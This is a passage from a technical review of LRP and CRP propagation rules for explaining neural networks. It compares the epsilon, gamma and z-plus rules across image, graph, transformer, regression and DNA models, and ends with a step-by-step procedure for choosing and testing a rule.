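The basic rule sends the background node 0.3 through the first neuron and −0.3 through the second, which add up to zero. Z-plus drops the second message and keeps the first. If the background value were −0.3, the two messages would swap signs and z-plus would again assign the node 0.3. Random values in the background therefore do not average out under z-plus.

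The planted tasks also suit the basic and epsilon rules because each label depended on a weighted sum of node values. A three-layer network that learns such a task may stay nearly linear, in which case its gradient is unlikely to shatter. These results may not hold for a deep network that classifies photographs.

All four rules did badly on the needle task. They ranked the true node first about 27% to 33% of the time and gave it 17% to 23% of the relevance, compared with 12.5% by chance for both measures. The low scores may partly reflect a poor network, since the one in this comparison was only about 80% accurate on the task. If it relied on the wrong nodes, a faithful map should mark those nodes.

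Higgins and colleagues also compared the epsilon rule with gradient saliency, using networks that solved every task perfectly.

| Signal | Gradient saliency | Epsilon rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hub | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Pathway | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Cascade | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The numbers are the average share of absolute relevance, or absolute gradient, on the true nodes. Gradient saliency did better on the needle, where it ranked the true node first every time, while the epsilon rule did so 70% of the time. Integrated Gradients matched the epsilon rule to within 0.01 on all three signals in the table. The epsilon rule's advantage over gradient saliency may therefore come from measuring contributions and not from LRP in particular.

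The epsilon rule's shares in this table are mostly lower than the 93% to 98% in the comparison of rules. The two experiments must have used different networks or counted relevance differently. The ranking of the rules is more reliable than the exact percentages, although each figure in the main comparison comes from only 20 test graphs.

### Removing channels instead of pixels

CRP ranks channels before it draws conditional maps, so it matters which rule ranks them best. Dreyer and colleagues tested this on UNet and DeepLabV3+, which label every pixel of an image with a class, and on YOLOv5 and YOLOv6, which draw boxes around objects. The researchers summed each channel's relevance over all positions, then set the channels to zero, starting with the most relevant. They repeated the test for about 20 layers per network, with 100 randomly chosen predictions.

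Each cell below gives the removal score, then the insertion score. Both are areas based on the change in the network's output, and higher is better. Scores can be compared within a column but not between columns.

| Method | UNet | DeepLabV3+ | YOLOv5 | YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon | 4.54 / 5.38 | 3.25 / 3.29 | 2.43 / 2.79 | 1.42 / 1.42 |
| Gamma | 4.51 / 5.16 | 2.78 / 2.75 | 2.07 / 2.63 | 1.34 / 1.72 |
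| Z-plus | 4.24 / 4.64 | 2.52 / 2.62 | 1.89 / 2.49 | 1.23 / 1.66 |
| Gradient | 4.45 / 5.25 | 3.66 / 3.77 | 1.81 / 2.36 | 1.10 / 1.23 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.41 / 5.27 | 3.79 / 3.91 | 1.81 / 2.37 | 1.11 / 1.25 |
| Activation | 2.83 / 3.49 | 2.10 / 2.36 | 1.49 / 2.17 | 0.82 / 1.14 |

Among the LRP rules, epsilon had the best removal score on all four networks and the best insertion score on three. Gamma beat z-plus in all eight comparisons. In the removal test, z-plus scored 7% below epsilon on the UNet and 22% below it on DeepLabV3+ and YOLOv5. Gamma and epsilon differed by only 0.03 on the UNet, which is too small to mean much.

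Every LRP rule also beat activation on every network. This supports ranking channels by relevance, as CRP does, whichever rule a user chooses. Activation doesn't show which channels matter for one object when an image contains several. For example, a channel that responds to a horse's rider may be highly active while the network is labelling the horse.

LRP did better than gradients on the two YOLO networks, but the plain gradient and Grad-CAM beat all three rules on DeepLabV3+. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over a channel's positions before multiplying it by the activations. This averaging may remove some of the noise that the epsilon rule keeps.

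### Why zeroing channels suits the epsilon rule

The epsilon rule has a built-in advantage in this kind of test. In a ReLU network with a tiny ε, the relevance of channel c is

R_c = Σ_(j∈c) a_j · ∂f/∂a_j,

where a_j is the activation of neuron j and f is the output being explained. A first-order Taylor expansion estimates what happens to f if all the activations in the channel fall to zero:

f(without c) ≈ f − Σ_(j∈c) a_j · ∂f/∂a_j = f − R_c.

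The channel's relevance is therefore the linear estimate of the drop that the test measures. Epsilon estimates this drop more directly than z-plus, which compares the neuron's inputs with a different reference state. This doesn't make the test unfair, since it is reasonable to want to know the effect of switching off a channel.

The estimate is most accurate while the network is still close to its original state. This fits the curves from Dreyer and colleagues, where turning off channels in the order given by epsilon, the gradient or Grad-CAM often caused the steepest initial fall, while gamma and z-plus often did better after many channels were off. They suggest that gamma and z-plus capture the important features more globally because they filter out noise.

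An insertion test starts with every channel in the layer off, far from the state in which the rule calculated relevance. This may explain the exception in the table, where epsilon scored 1.42 on YOLOv6, below gamma at 1.72 and z-plus at 1.66. But epsilon did best in the insertion test on the other three networks, so the starting point alone does not determine the result.

For CRP, the first few channels matter most because a typical display shows only about five. A rule that identifies those correctly but misranks the hundredth would still give a useful explanation. The averages in the table cover the whole curve, so they probably understate epsilon's advantage for this purpose.

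### Faithful rankings can be hard to read

Dreyer and colleagues also measured how much effort it takes to interpret an explanation. They scaled each image's channel relevances so that the absolute values added up to 100%, then measured how much a channel's share varied between images of the same class and how many channels it took to reach 80% of the total.

| Method | Variation, UNet | Variation, YOLOv6 | Channels for 80%, UNet | Channels for 80%, YOLOv6 |
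|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon | 0.84 | 0.94 | 26.5% | 23.1% |
| Gamma | 0.72 | 0.57 | 22.2% | 18.1% |
| Z-plus | 0.48 | 0.40 | 26.9% | 22.4% |
| Activation | 0.28 | 0.23 | 61.4% | 45.9% |

Of the three rules, epsilon varied most on all four networks, and z-plus varied least. Gamma needed the fewest channels on every network except YOLOv5, where epsilon needed fewer. Dreyer and colleagues conclude that gamma is a good compromise between faithfulness and complexity in most of their experiments.

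A network can use different evidence in two pictures of a bus, such as the wheels in one and the yellow and black paint in the other. A faithful explanation should then differ between them. Activation had the lowest variation but also the lowest faithfulness, so variation alone cannot measure the quality of an explanation.

Some of epsilon's variation is probably noise. In a 2022 preprint, Dreyer and colleagues report noisy channel scores for epsilon and the gradient, especially in low layers but also in some high ones, such as layer 20 of the UNet. This weakens the usual assumption that the epsilon rule is safe near the output and becomes noisy only in lower layers.

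### The best heatmap and the best ranking

Dreyer and colleagues found that epsilon ranked channels most faithfully of the LRP rules in nearly all their tests. However, they drew most of their heatmaps with z-plus in the convolutional layers because those maps are easier to read. For YOLOv6, they used gamma, which gave stable heatmaps and was more faithful than z-plus.

In CRP, a channel's relevance depends only on the rules in the layers above it, and the rules in the layers below determine how that relevance spreads over the pixels. A user can therefore rank the channels of one layer with epsilon and draw their conditional maps with z-plus. Z-plus normally conserves relevance, so each map still adds up to the total that epsilon assigned to the channel. To study a different layer this way, the user has to reassign the rules, because the layers between the old one and the new one change from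 below to above the channels being studied, or the reverse.

Conditional maps need a separate test, because their relevance can add up to the correct total and still fall on the wrong pixels. Dreyer and colleagues devised one that uses the image background. For each channel, they calculated a context score, which is the share of positive relevance that falls outside the object. They then altered the background in eight ways, using noise or plain colours, and measured how much the channel's relevance changed. A channel that relies on the background should score highly on both measures.

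| Method | Correlation | Typical difference between the two scores |
|---|---|---|
| L-CRP conditional maps | 69.4% | 15.7 to 19.8 points |
| LRP relevance within the hidden layer | 66.8% | 16.9 to 21.9 points |
| Activation | 65.1% | 35.5 to 47.6 points |
| Grad-CAM | 24.7% | 23.1 to 27.8 points |

The conditional maps did best, though only slightly better than a channel's relevance at its own positions, which has a lower resolution. The maps used z-plus, and the test did not compare them with epsilon or gamma maps. Both scores also rely on relevance, so the test partly measures whether LRP is self-consistent.

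Switching off the background channels gives more independent evidence. Setting the dog channels to zero lowered the frisbee output by about 6% when a dog was present and had no significant effect otherwise. In some pictures of surfers, switching off three person-related channels out of 512 was enough for YOLOv6 to miss the surfboard. Switching off surfboard channels affected the detection of people less. This matches the training data, where 97% of surfboards appeared with a person but only 5% of people with a surfboard.

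### Pruning as a test of channel relevance

Pruning tests the bottom of a channel ranking. It shrinks a network by deleting the channels that matter least over many images, and it succeeds if the network remains accurate. Yeom and colleagues (2021) used LRP relevance to choose which channels to delete in *Pruning by Explaining*. Hatefi and colleagues (2024) tuned the propagation rules for pruning in *Pruning By Explaining Revisited*, and a 2025 successor applied the approach to language models.

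A good rule for pruning may differ from a good rule for explaining one prediction. Suppose channel X has a relevance of 5 for one image and −5 for another, while channel Y has a relevance of 1 for both. Summing the relevances gives 0 for X and 2 for Y, so pruning would delete X, although it strongly affects both predictions. Summing absolute values gives 10 and 2, so pruning would keep X. Relevances can cancel like this under signed rules such as epsilon and gamma, but not if every layer uses z-plus and the class score is positive. The results of comparing rules by pruning therefore also depend on how researchers combine relevances across images.

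Pruning also tests the low end of the relevance ranking, which a CRP user rarely sees. A network can keep its accuracy after losing its 100 least relevant channels even if the top five are ranked in the wrong order. Good pruning results therefore show that low relevance identifies dispensable channels, but they are weaker evidence that the channels in a CRP display are the most important ones.

### Why the results disagree

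Depth accounts for part of the disagreement. Montavon and colleagues reported in 2017 that the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, an early image classifier, but that z-plus was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. In the three-layer graph network, positive and negative contributions cancel, which helps the epsilon rule by removing irrelevant background nodes. In a deep classifier, they cancel over so many paths that small changes in the input can disrupt the cancellation.

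The same reasoning may explain why different rules do best for pixels and channels. Relevance passes through the entire network to reach a pixel, but only through the upper layers to reach most channels, so the linear estimate behind the epsilon rule should be more accurate for channels. Dreyer and colleagues averaged their main scores over high and low layers, so those scores cannot confirm this. Their results also varied strongly between layers, because connections that skip layers make the network depend on some layers more than others.

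The best rule may also depend on the type of data. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) notes that a small ε worked well for convolutional networks that process text, while image networks did well with composites or with z-plus throughout. Text networks of that period were usually shallower than image classifiers, so depth may explain some or all of the difference.

The ranking can also change with the rules' settings and the measure used. The "gamma rule" uses γ = 0.25 in one study and γ = 1,000 in another, with different formulas for neurons whose sum is negative. Zhang and colleagues tuned their rules, whereas Dreyer and colleagues used a default γ. A grid test measures whether relevance stays in the right region, and smooth positive maps do well on it. A channel test measures how well relevance predicts the effect of activations falling to zero, which epsilon approximates directly.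 A rule can therefore do well on one test and poorly on the other, and both results can be correct.

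## Which rule should be used in which layer and which kind of network?

No single rule suits every layer, so most users of LRP and CRP combine several in a composite. Near the output, a signed rule such as epsilon preserves evidence against a class and the differences between classes. In the many convolutional layers below, z-plus or gamma keeps noise from building up. The first layer often gets its own rule because its inputs are pixel values, which can be negative after preprocessing.

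### The composite in the CRP experiments

For VGG-16 and ResNet networks, Achtibat and colleagues used a composite that they call epsilon-plus-flat.

| Layers | Rule | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Epsilon | Each neuron receives the relevance it contributed |
| Convolutional, except the first | Z-plus | Noisy gradients have less influence |
| First convolutional | Flat | It smooths the map and ignores how the pixels were scaled |

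The flat rule is the same even split that the researchers use to find a channel's receptive field:

R_(i←j) = R_j / n_j,

where n_j is the number of inputs connected to neuron j. A first-layer filter in VGG-16 covers three by three pixels in three colours, so n_j is 27 and each pixel gets one ninth of the neuron's relevance. Away from the image border, a pixel's relevance is therefore the average over the nine filter positions that include it. A line of relevance one pixel wide becomes three pixels wide, at a third of the intensity. The map can no longer show which pixel or colour within the filter's window mattered. ResNet34 starts with filters of seven by seven pixels, so the flat rule blurs its maps more.

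In return, the map no longer depends on which colour the preprocessing sets to zero. In the CRP experiments, the preprocessing sets the average colour to zero, so a pixel of that colour would get no relevance under the epsilon rule.

Channel rankings in a hidden layer depend only on the rules used in the layers above it, so the flat rule has no effect on them. In VGG-16, relevance passes through three fully connected layers with the epsilon rule before it reaches the convolutional layers. ResNet34 has only one fully connected layer, so z-plus has more influence on its rankings.

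### Keeping negative evidence further down

*Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation: An Overview* (Montavon, Binder and colleagues, 2019) describes another composite for VGG-16. It uses the basic rule near the output. In the middle layers it uses epsilon, which filters out weak and spurious variation. In the lower layers it uses gamma, which spreads relevance over whole features and so makes the map easier to read. For the pixels, it uses the variant of z-plus that accounts for their minimum and maximum values.

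The two composites differ most in the middle of the network. Epsilon-plus-flat discards negative contributions in nearly every convolutional layer, while the epsilon-and-gamma scheme passes some of them down. The epsilon-and-gamma scheme should keep the conditional maps of overlapping channels more distinct, but with more noise. This is an inference from how the rules behave, so a user who needs to tell such channels apart should compare both.

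### Why two identical functions can get different maps

LRP's results depend on both the function a network computes and how a program divides the network into layers. Canonization rewrites the network in a standard form without changing its output, so that the propagation rules work as intended.

Batch normalization is the most common reason to do this. Once training is over, a batch normalization layer subtracts a fixed mean μ from a neuron's weighted sum z, divides by a fixed spread σ, multiplies by a scale s and adds a shift t:

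y = s · (z − μ)/σ + t.

This is a linear function of z, so it can be merged into the layer below. If that layer has weights w and bias b, the merged layer has weights s·w/σ and bias s·(b − μ)/σ + t. It produces the same y for every input.

The relevances can still change. Suppose two inputs contribute 6 and −2, so z is 4. Batch normalization subtracts 5 and multiplies by −1, which gives an activation of 1. In the merged layer, the contributions are −6 and 2 and the bias is 5. The table shows how much of a relevance of 1 each input receives if the program passes relevance unchanged through a separate batch normalization layer.

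| Rule | Separate layers | Merged layer |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1.5, −0.5 | −6, 2 |
| Z-plus | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

With separate layers, z-plus gives all the relevance to the first input, even though that input lowers the neuron's activation. Setting it to zero would raise the activation to 7, while setting the second input to zero would switch the neuron off. With the layers merged, z-plus correctly assigns the relevance to the second input. Earlier studies that Achtibat and colleagues cite found that merging significantly improved explanations.

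Where a skip connection rejoins the main path, the network adds two sets of activations, and LRP should divide the relevance between them in proportion. An ordinary gradient pass copies the full value to both branches, and a program that does the same with relevance doubles the total at every such addition.

### What changes in a transformer

Transformers process tokens, pieces of text or patches of an image, each represented by a list of numbers. An attention layer updates a token with a weighted average of "value" vectors from the tokens it attends to. The layer computes the weights by comparing "query" and "key" vectors and applying a softmax. The usual LRP rules assume fixed weights, but in an attention layer both the weights and the values depend on the input.

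Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, added rules for the three operations that cause trouble.

When the network multiplies an attention weight by a value, each factor gets half of the product's relevance. For example, attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and values of 4 and 8 give products of 3 and 2, which add up to 5. If the sum's relevance is also 5, the products receive 3 and 2, so the two weights receive 1.5 and 1, and so do the two values. Applying the epsilon rule to each factor without halving would double the total relevance.

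**Softmax.** If x_i is an input to the softmax, s_i the corresponding output and R_i′ the relevance of that output, the rule is

R_i = x_i · (R_i′ − s_i · Σ_j R_j′).

A softmax with inputs of 2 and 0 gives outputs of about 0.88 and 0.12. If the first output has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first input receives 2 · (1 − 0.88), or about 0.24, and the second receives zero. The rest goes to an implicit bias, because a softmax gives positive outputs even when all its inputs are zero. Some earlier methods assigned all the relevance to the inputs. An input of zero could then receive a non-zero amount, which the next step divided by nearly zero. In an example with a text about Mount Everest, this produced relevances of up to 10¹⁵ in size, compared with at most about 4 under AttnLRP.

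**Normalization.** Transformers divide each token's numbers by their spread. Doubling the input also doubles the spread, so the output stays the same. The sum of gradient times input across this step is therefore almost zero, and nearly all the relevance would disappear. AttnLRP treats the spread as a constant and passes relevance through the division unchanged, as Ali, Schnake and colleagues had proposed in *XAI for Transformers* (2022).

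### Gamma for images, epsilon for text

In the linear layers, AttnLRP uses the epsilon rule for language models and the gamma rule for vision transformers. Achtibat and colleagues saw pronounced noise in the maps of vision transformers but no visible noise in those of language models.

They tested both choices by deleting tokens, once from most to least relevant and once from least to most relevant. The scores below are the areas between the two resulting curves, and higher is better. The older LRP method, from Ali and colleagues, treats the attention weights as constants and propagates relevance only through the values.

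| Method | Vision transformer, ImageNet | LLaMA 2-7b, film reviews | LLaMA 2-7b, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Older LRP, epsilon | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| Older LRP, gamma | 6.06 | not tested | not tested |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 (gamma) | 2.50 (epsilon) | 10.93 (epsilon) |

In the vision transformer, the choice between epsilon and gamma mattered much more than the treatment of attention. Replacing epsilon with gamma raised the older method's score by 3.53, and the new attention rules added only another 0.13. In the language model, where both LRP methods used epsilon, the attention rules made a clear difference.

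The evidence for using epsilon in language models is weaker than that for using gamma in vision transformers, because the comparison has no gamma results for LLaMA. Noise is also harder to see in text, where neighbouring words can legitimately have very different relevances. The researchers list the need to adjust γ for vision transformers as a remaining limitation.

Later work has mostly built on these rules. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses them to score tokens in models that process both images and text. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of convolutional networks and vision transformers, describes standard LRP rules as often failing on vision transformers. Older results for "LRP on transformers" also need care because, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language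 Models* (2025), early programs applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the fully connected blocks between them.

One remaining problem is that halving relevance at each product makes the result depend on how a program groups the factors. If it computes a·b·c as (a·b)·c, c gets half the relevance and a gets a quarter. If it computes a·(b·c), a gets half. The function is the same in both cases, so this is another example of the network's layout affecting the explanation.

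Another difficulty is that a transformer usually needs separate information about each token's position. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) presents assigning relevance to position as the step that was missing. For instance, if a vision transformer adds a position vector to each patch, a map that keeps only the relevance of the patch's content omits part of the total relevance.

### Choosing a unit for CRP in transformers

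Transformers have no convolutional channels, so CRP users have to choose another unit. One option is a neuron in the fully connected blocks, which plays a similar role to a channel because it applies the same weights to every token.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues ranked such neurons in Phi-1.5, a small language model that completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". One of the most relevant neurons responded to text about cold temperatures. They switched it off and strongly amplified another neuron that responded to sweets. The model then wrote that the ice bear lives in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". This showed that changing these neurons can steer the output, but it did not isolate the effect of the cold neuron because both were changed at once. The example texts came from activation maximization, not RelMax.

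Another option is to treat each attention head, one of several parallel attention calculations in a layer, as a concept. *Head-CRP*, a set of undated slides on the website of Masaryk University's computing faculty, does this for the 72 heads of a small vision transformer. No published paper appears to describe the method, so its results deserve less weight than those of AttnLRP.

The slides are still useful as a warning about ε. Within one block of layers, relevance grew by a factor of up to about 2,700 with ε = 10⁻⁶, but by less than 1.4 with ε = 0.1. The slides attribute the instability partly to GELU, an activation function that produces many values near zero. But GELU's output is between 0 and 1 times its input, so relevance proportional to that output should shrink along with the denominator. A likelier cause is that the program passes relevance unchanged through the whole normalization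 layer, including the subtraction of the mean and the added shift. An input near zero can then receive substantial relevance, a problem AttnLRP's rules avoid. A larger ε would limit the growth without correcting this error.

*Head-CRP* recommends gradient times activation instead, which is reasonable for ranking heads because it estimates the effect of switching a head off. The paper's basic heatmaps are less informative than CRP's conditional maps because each one multiplies a head's score by that head's attention pattern. For a given image, a head's heatmap therefore has the same pattern for every class, and only its sign and strength change.

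### Regression and graph networks

A regression model predicts a quantity, such as a temperature, instead of a class. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that the sign and size of each influence matter more in regression than in classification, because there is no class boundary to give an explanation context. This favours a signed rule, because z-plus can leave out the inputs that lowered a forecast.

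Higgs and colleagues classify both LRP and gradient times input as methods with an implicit baseline, meaning that the method fixes the comparison point rather than letting the user choose it. Their network receives standardised inputs, so the basic rule compares each variable with its long-run average.

In one study, researchers trained a network to predict the Lorenz-63 system, a simple chaotic model with three variables, whose known equations let them calculate what each variable should contribute. The network explained 99.99% of the variance in its test data, but its attributions sometimes differed most from the physics where its forecasts were best. An attribution map that looks physically wrong may therefore accurately show what the network learned. Choosing ε or γ to make the map match the physics could hide the network's mistake.

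For graphs, Higgins and colleagues chose the epsilon rule for their main analysis after it did well on planted signals. They then applied it to a network that classified breast cancer data from 1,222 samples. Around four known cancer genes, epsilon concentrated relevance by a factor of 1.6 to 2.9, compared with 4.4 to 11.2 for Integrated Gradients. The two methods had performed almost equally on the planted hubs, pathways and cascades. The network may not have relied on the known cancer genes, so the gap doesn't prove that epsilon was less faithful. But it does show that methods that perform similarly on small artificial graphs may differ on real data.

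### Time series and DNA

For a transformer that forecasts time series, *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses the epsilon rule, implemented as a modified gradient multiplied by the input. The stated reasons are efficiency and simplicity, since one backward pass is enough. The method averages absolute relevance over many examples to find which variables influence which, so it does not show whether an influence is positive or negative.

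The October 2026 study of DNA sequences, *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing*, focuses on differences between cell types. It computes each filter's CRP relevance for every cell type and subtracts the filter's average, so a filter that supports every cell type equally gets a value of zero for each. For example, relevances of 5, 4.8 and 4.6 for three cell types become 0.2, 0 and −0.2.

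Centring makes the choice of rule more important. Z-plus layers above the filters can make the relevances for different outputs more alike, and centring leaves only the small differences between them. A signed rule in those layers should preserve more of those differences.

The study also groups filters whose relevances rise and fall together, and tests whole groups before single filters. Each test checks whether the relevance scores add information about the measured DNA activity beyond what the other filters provide. Redundant filters can each fail this test even when their group passes, because a near-copy carries the same information. The procedure limits the chance of any false discovery within a layer, unlike a simple list of the most relevant channels.

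### Software

Zennit, a PyTorch library, replaces the gradients in a backward pass with relevances and supports composites and canonization. The zennit-crp library adds conditional maps and RelMax. Achtibat and colleagues ran their experiments with zennit-crp 0.6, Zennit 0.4.6 and PyTorch 1.13.1. Later versions may have different defaults, so these are the better starting point for reproducing their results. When the CRP paper appeared, no library covered every LRP variant.

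For transformers, the AttnLRP researchers provide a library called LXT. According to its online documentation, *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers*, LXT supports language models and vision transformers and is under active development. The code has an open-source licence, but the documentation describes LRP itself as patented and free only for personal and scientific use. Companies should check these terms before building LRP into a product.

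DynamicLRP, the method in *Always Keep Your Promises*, works on the graph of elementary operations that PyTorch and similar frameworks record during a forward pass, so users need to write less new code for each architecture. They still have to choose the rules, and two ways of writing the same function can still produce different graphs.

### A procedure for choosing a rule

The following procedure combines these findings. The ranges are reasonable starting points, not published standards.

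1. **Canonize the network.** Merge batch normalization layers and make sure that skip connections divide relevance. The class scores should stay the same apart from rounding. Then run z-plus through the convolutional layers and add up the relevance at each layer, counting all branches. If the total doubles, a skip connection is probably copying relevance.

2. **Choose a starting composite.** The best choice depends on the network.

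| Network | Starting point | Alternative to test |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional image network | Epsilon in dense layers, z-plus in convolutional layers, flat in the first | Gamma in place of z-plus |
| Vision transformer | AttnLRP with gamma | Several values of γ |
| Language model | AttnLRP with epsilon | A larger ε |
| Shallow graph or regression network | Epsilon throughout | Gamma with γ = 0.25 |

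3. **Vary one setting at a time.** For gamma, try 0.1, 0.25, 1 and 10, along with the basic rule and z-plus as the two extremes. Use the generalised formula if activations or sums can be negative. For epsilon, first measure the typical size of the weighted sums in each layer, then set ε to 0.1%, 1% and 10% of it. A neuron with a typical sum then absorbs about 0.1%, 1% and 9% of its relevance. If the map changes drastically between the two smallest values, look for a division by nearly zero before raising ε further.

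4. **Test faithfulness on held-out data.** Choose the settings on one set of images and report results on another, so that the test doesn't reward settings tuned to it. For a channel ranking, switch off the top five channels and compare the fall in the score with the fall for other rules and for five random channels. For a heatmap, remove parts of the input and try more than one replacement, such as a blurred patch and an average colour. In a transformer, compare relevance with the effect of leaving out single tokens, since the two can diverge, as the title of *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) indicates.

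5. **Test robustness.** Add noise too weak to change the prediction and measure how much the map and the top five channels change. Scale the maps to the same length first, or a rule that merely shrinks relevance will look more stable.

6. **Make examples comparable.** RelMax favours images that the network classifies with a high score. This is useful within the training data, but it can exclude almost every image from an added dataset. Dividing each relevance by the layer's total absolute relevance gives the added images a better chance. However, it also removes the protection against images that the network barely recognises, so classes should then come from reliable labels.

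7. **Compare the top channels across settings.** Suppose a fur channel is in the top five under every rule, but a grass channel appears only under z-plus. The claim that the network used fur is then much safer than the claim that it used grass. Switching off the grass channel and running the network again shows whether the prediction depends on it. If several similar channels keep trading places, add up their relevance and test them as a group, because the concept may be stable even when the ranking of its channels is not.
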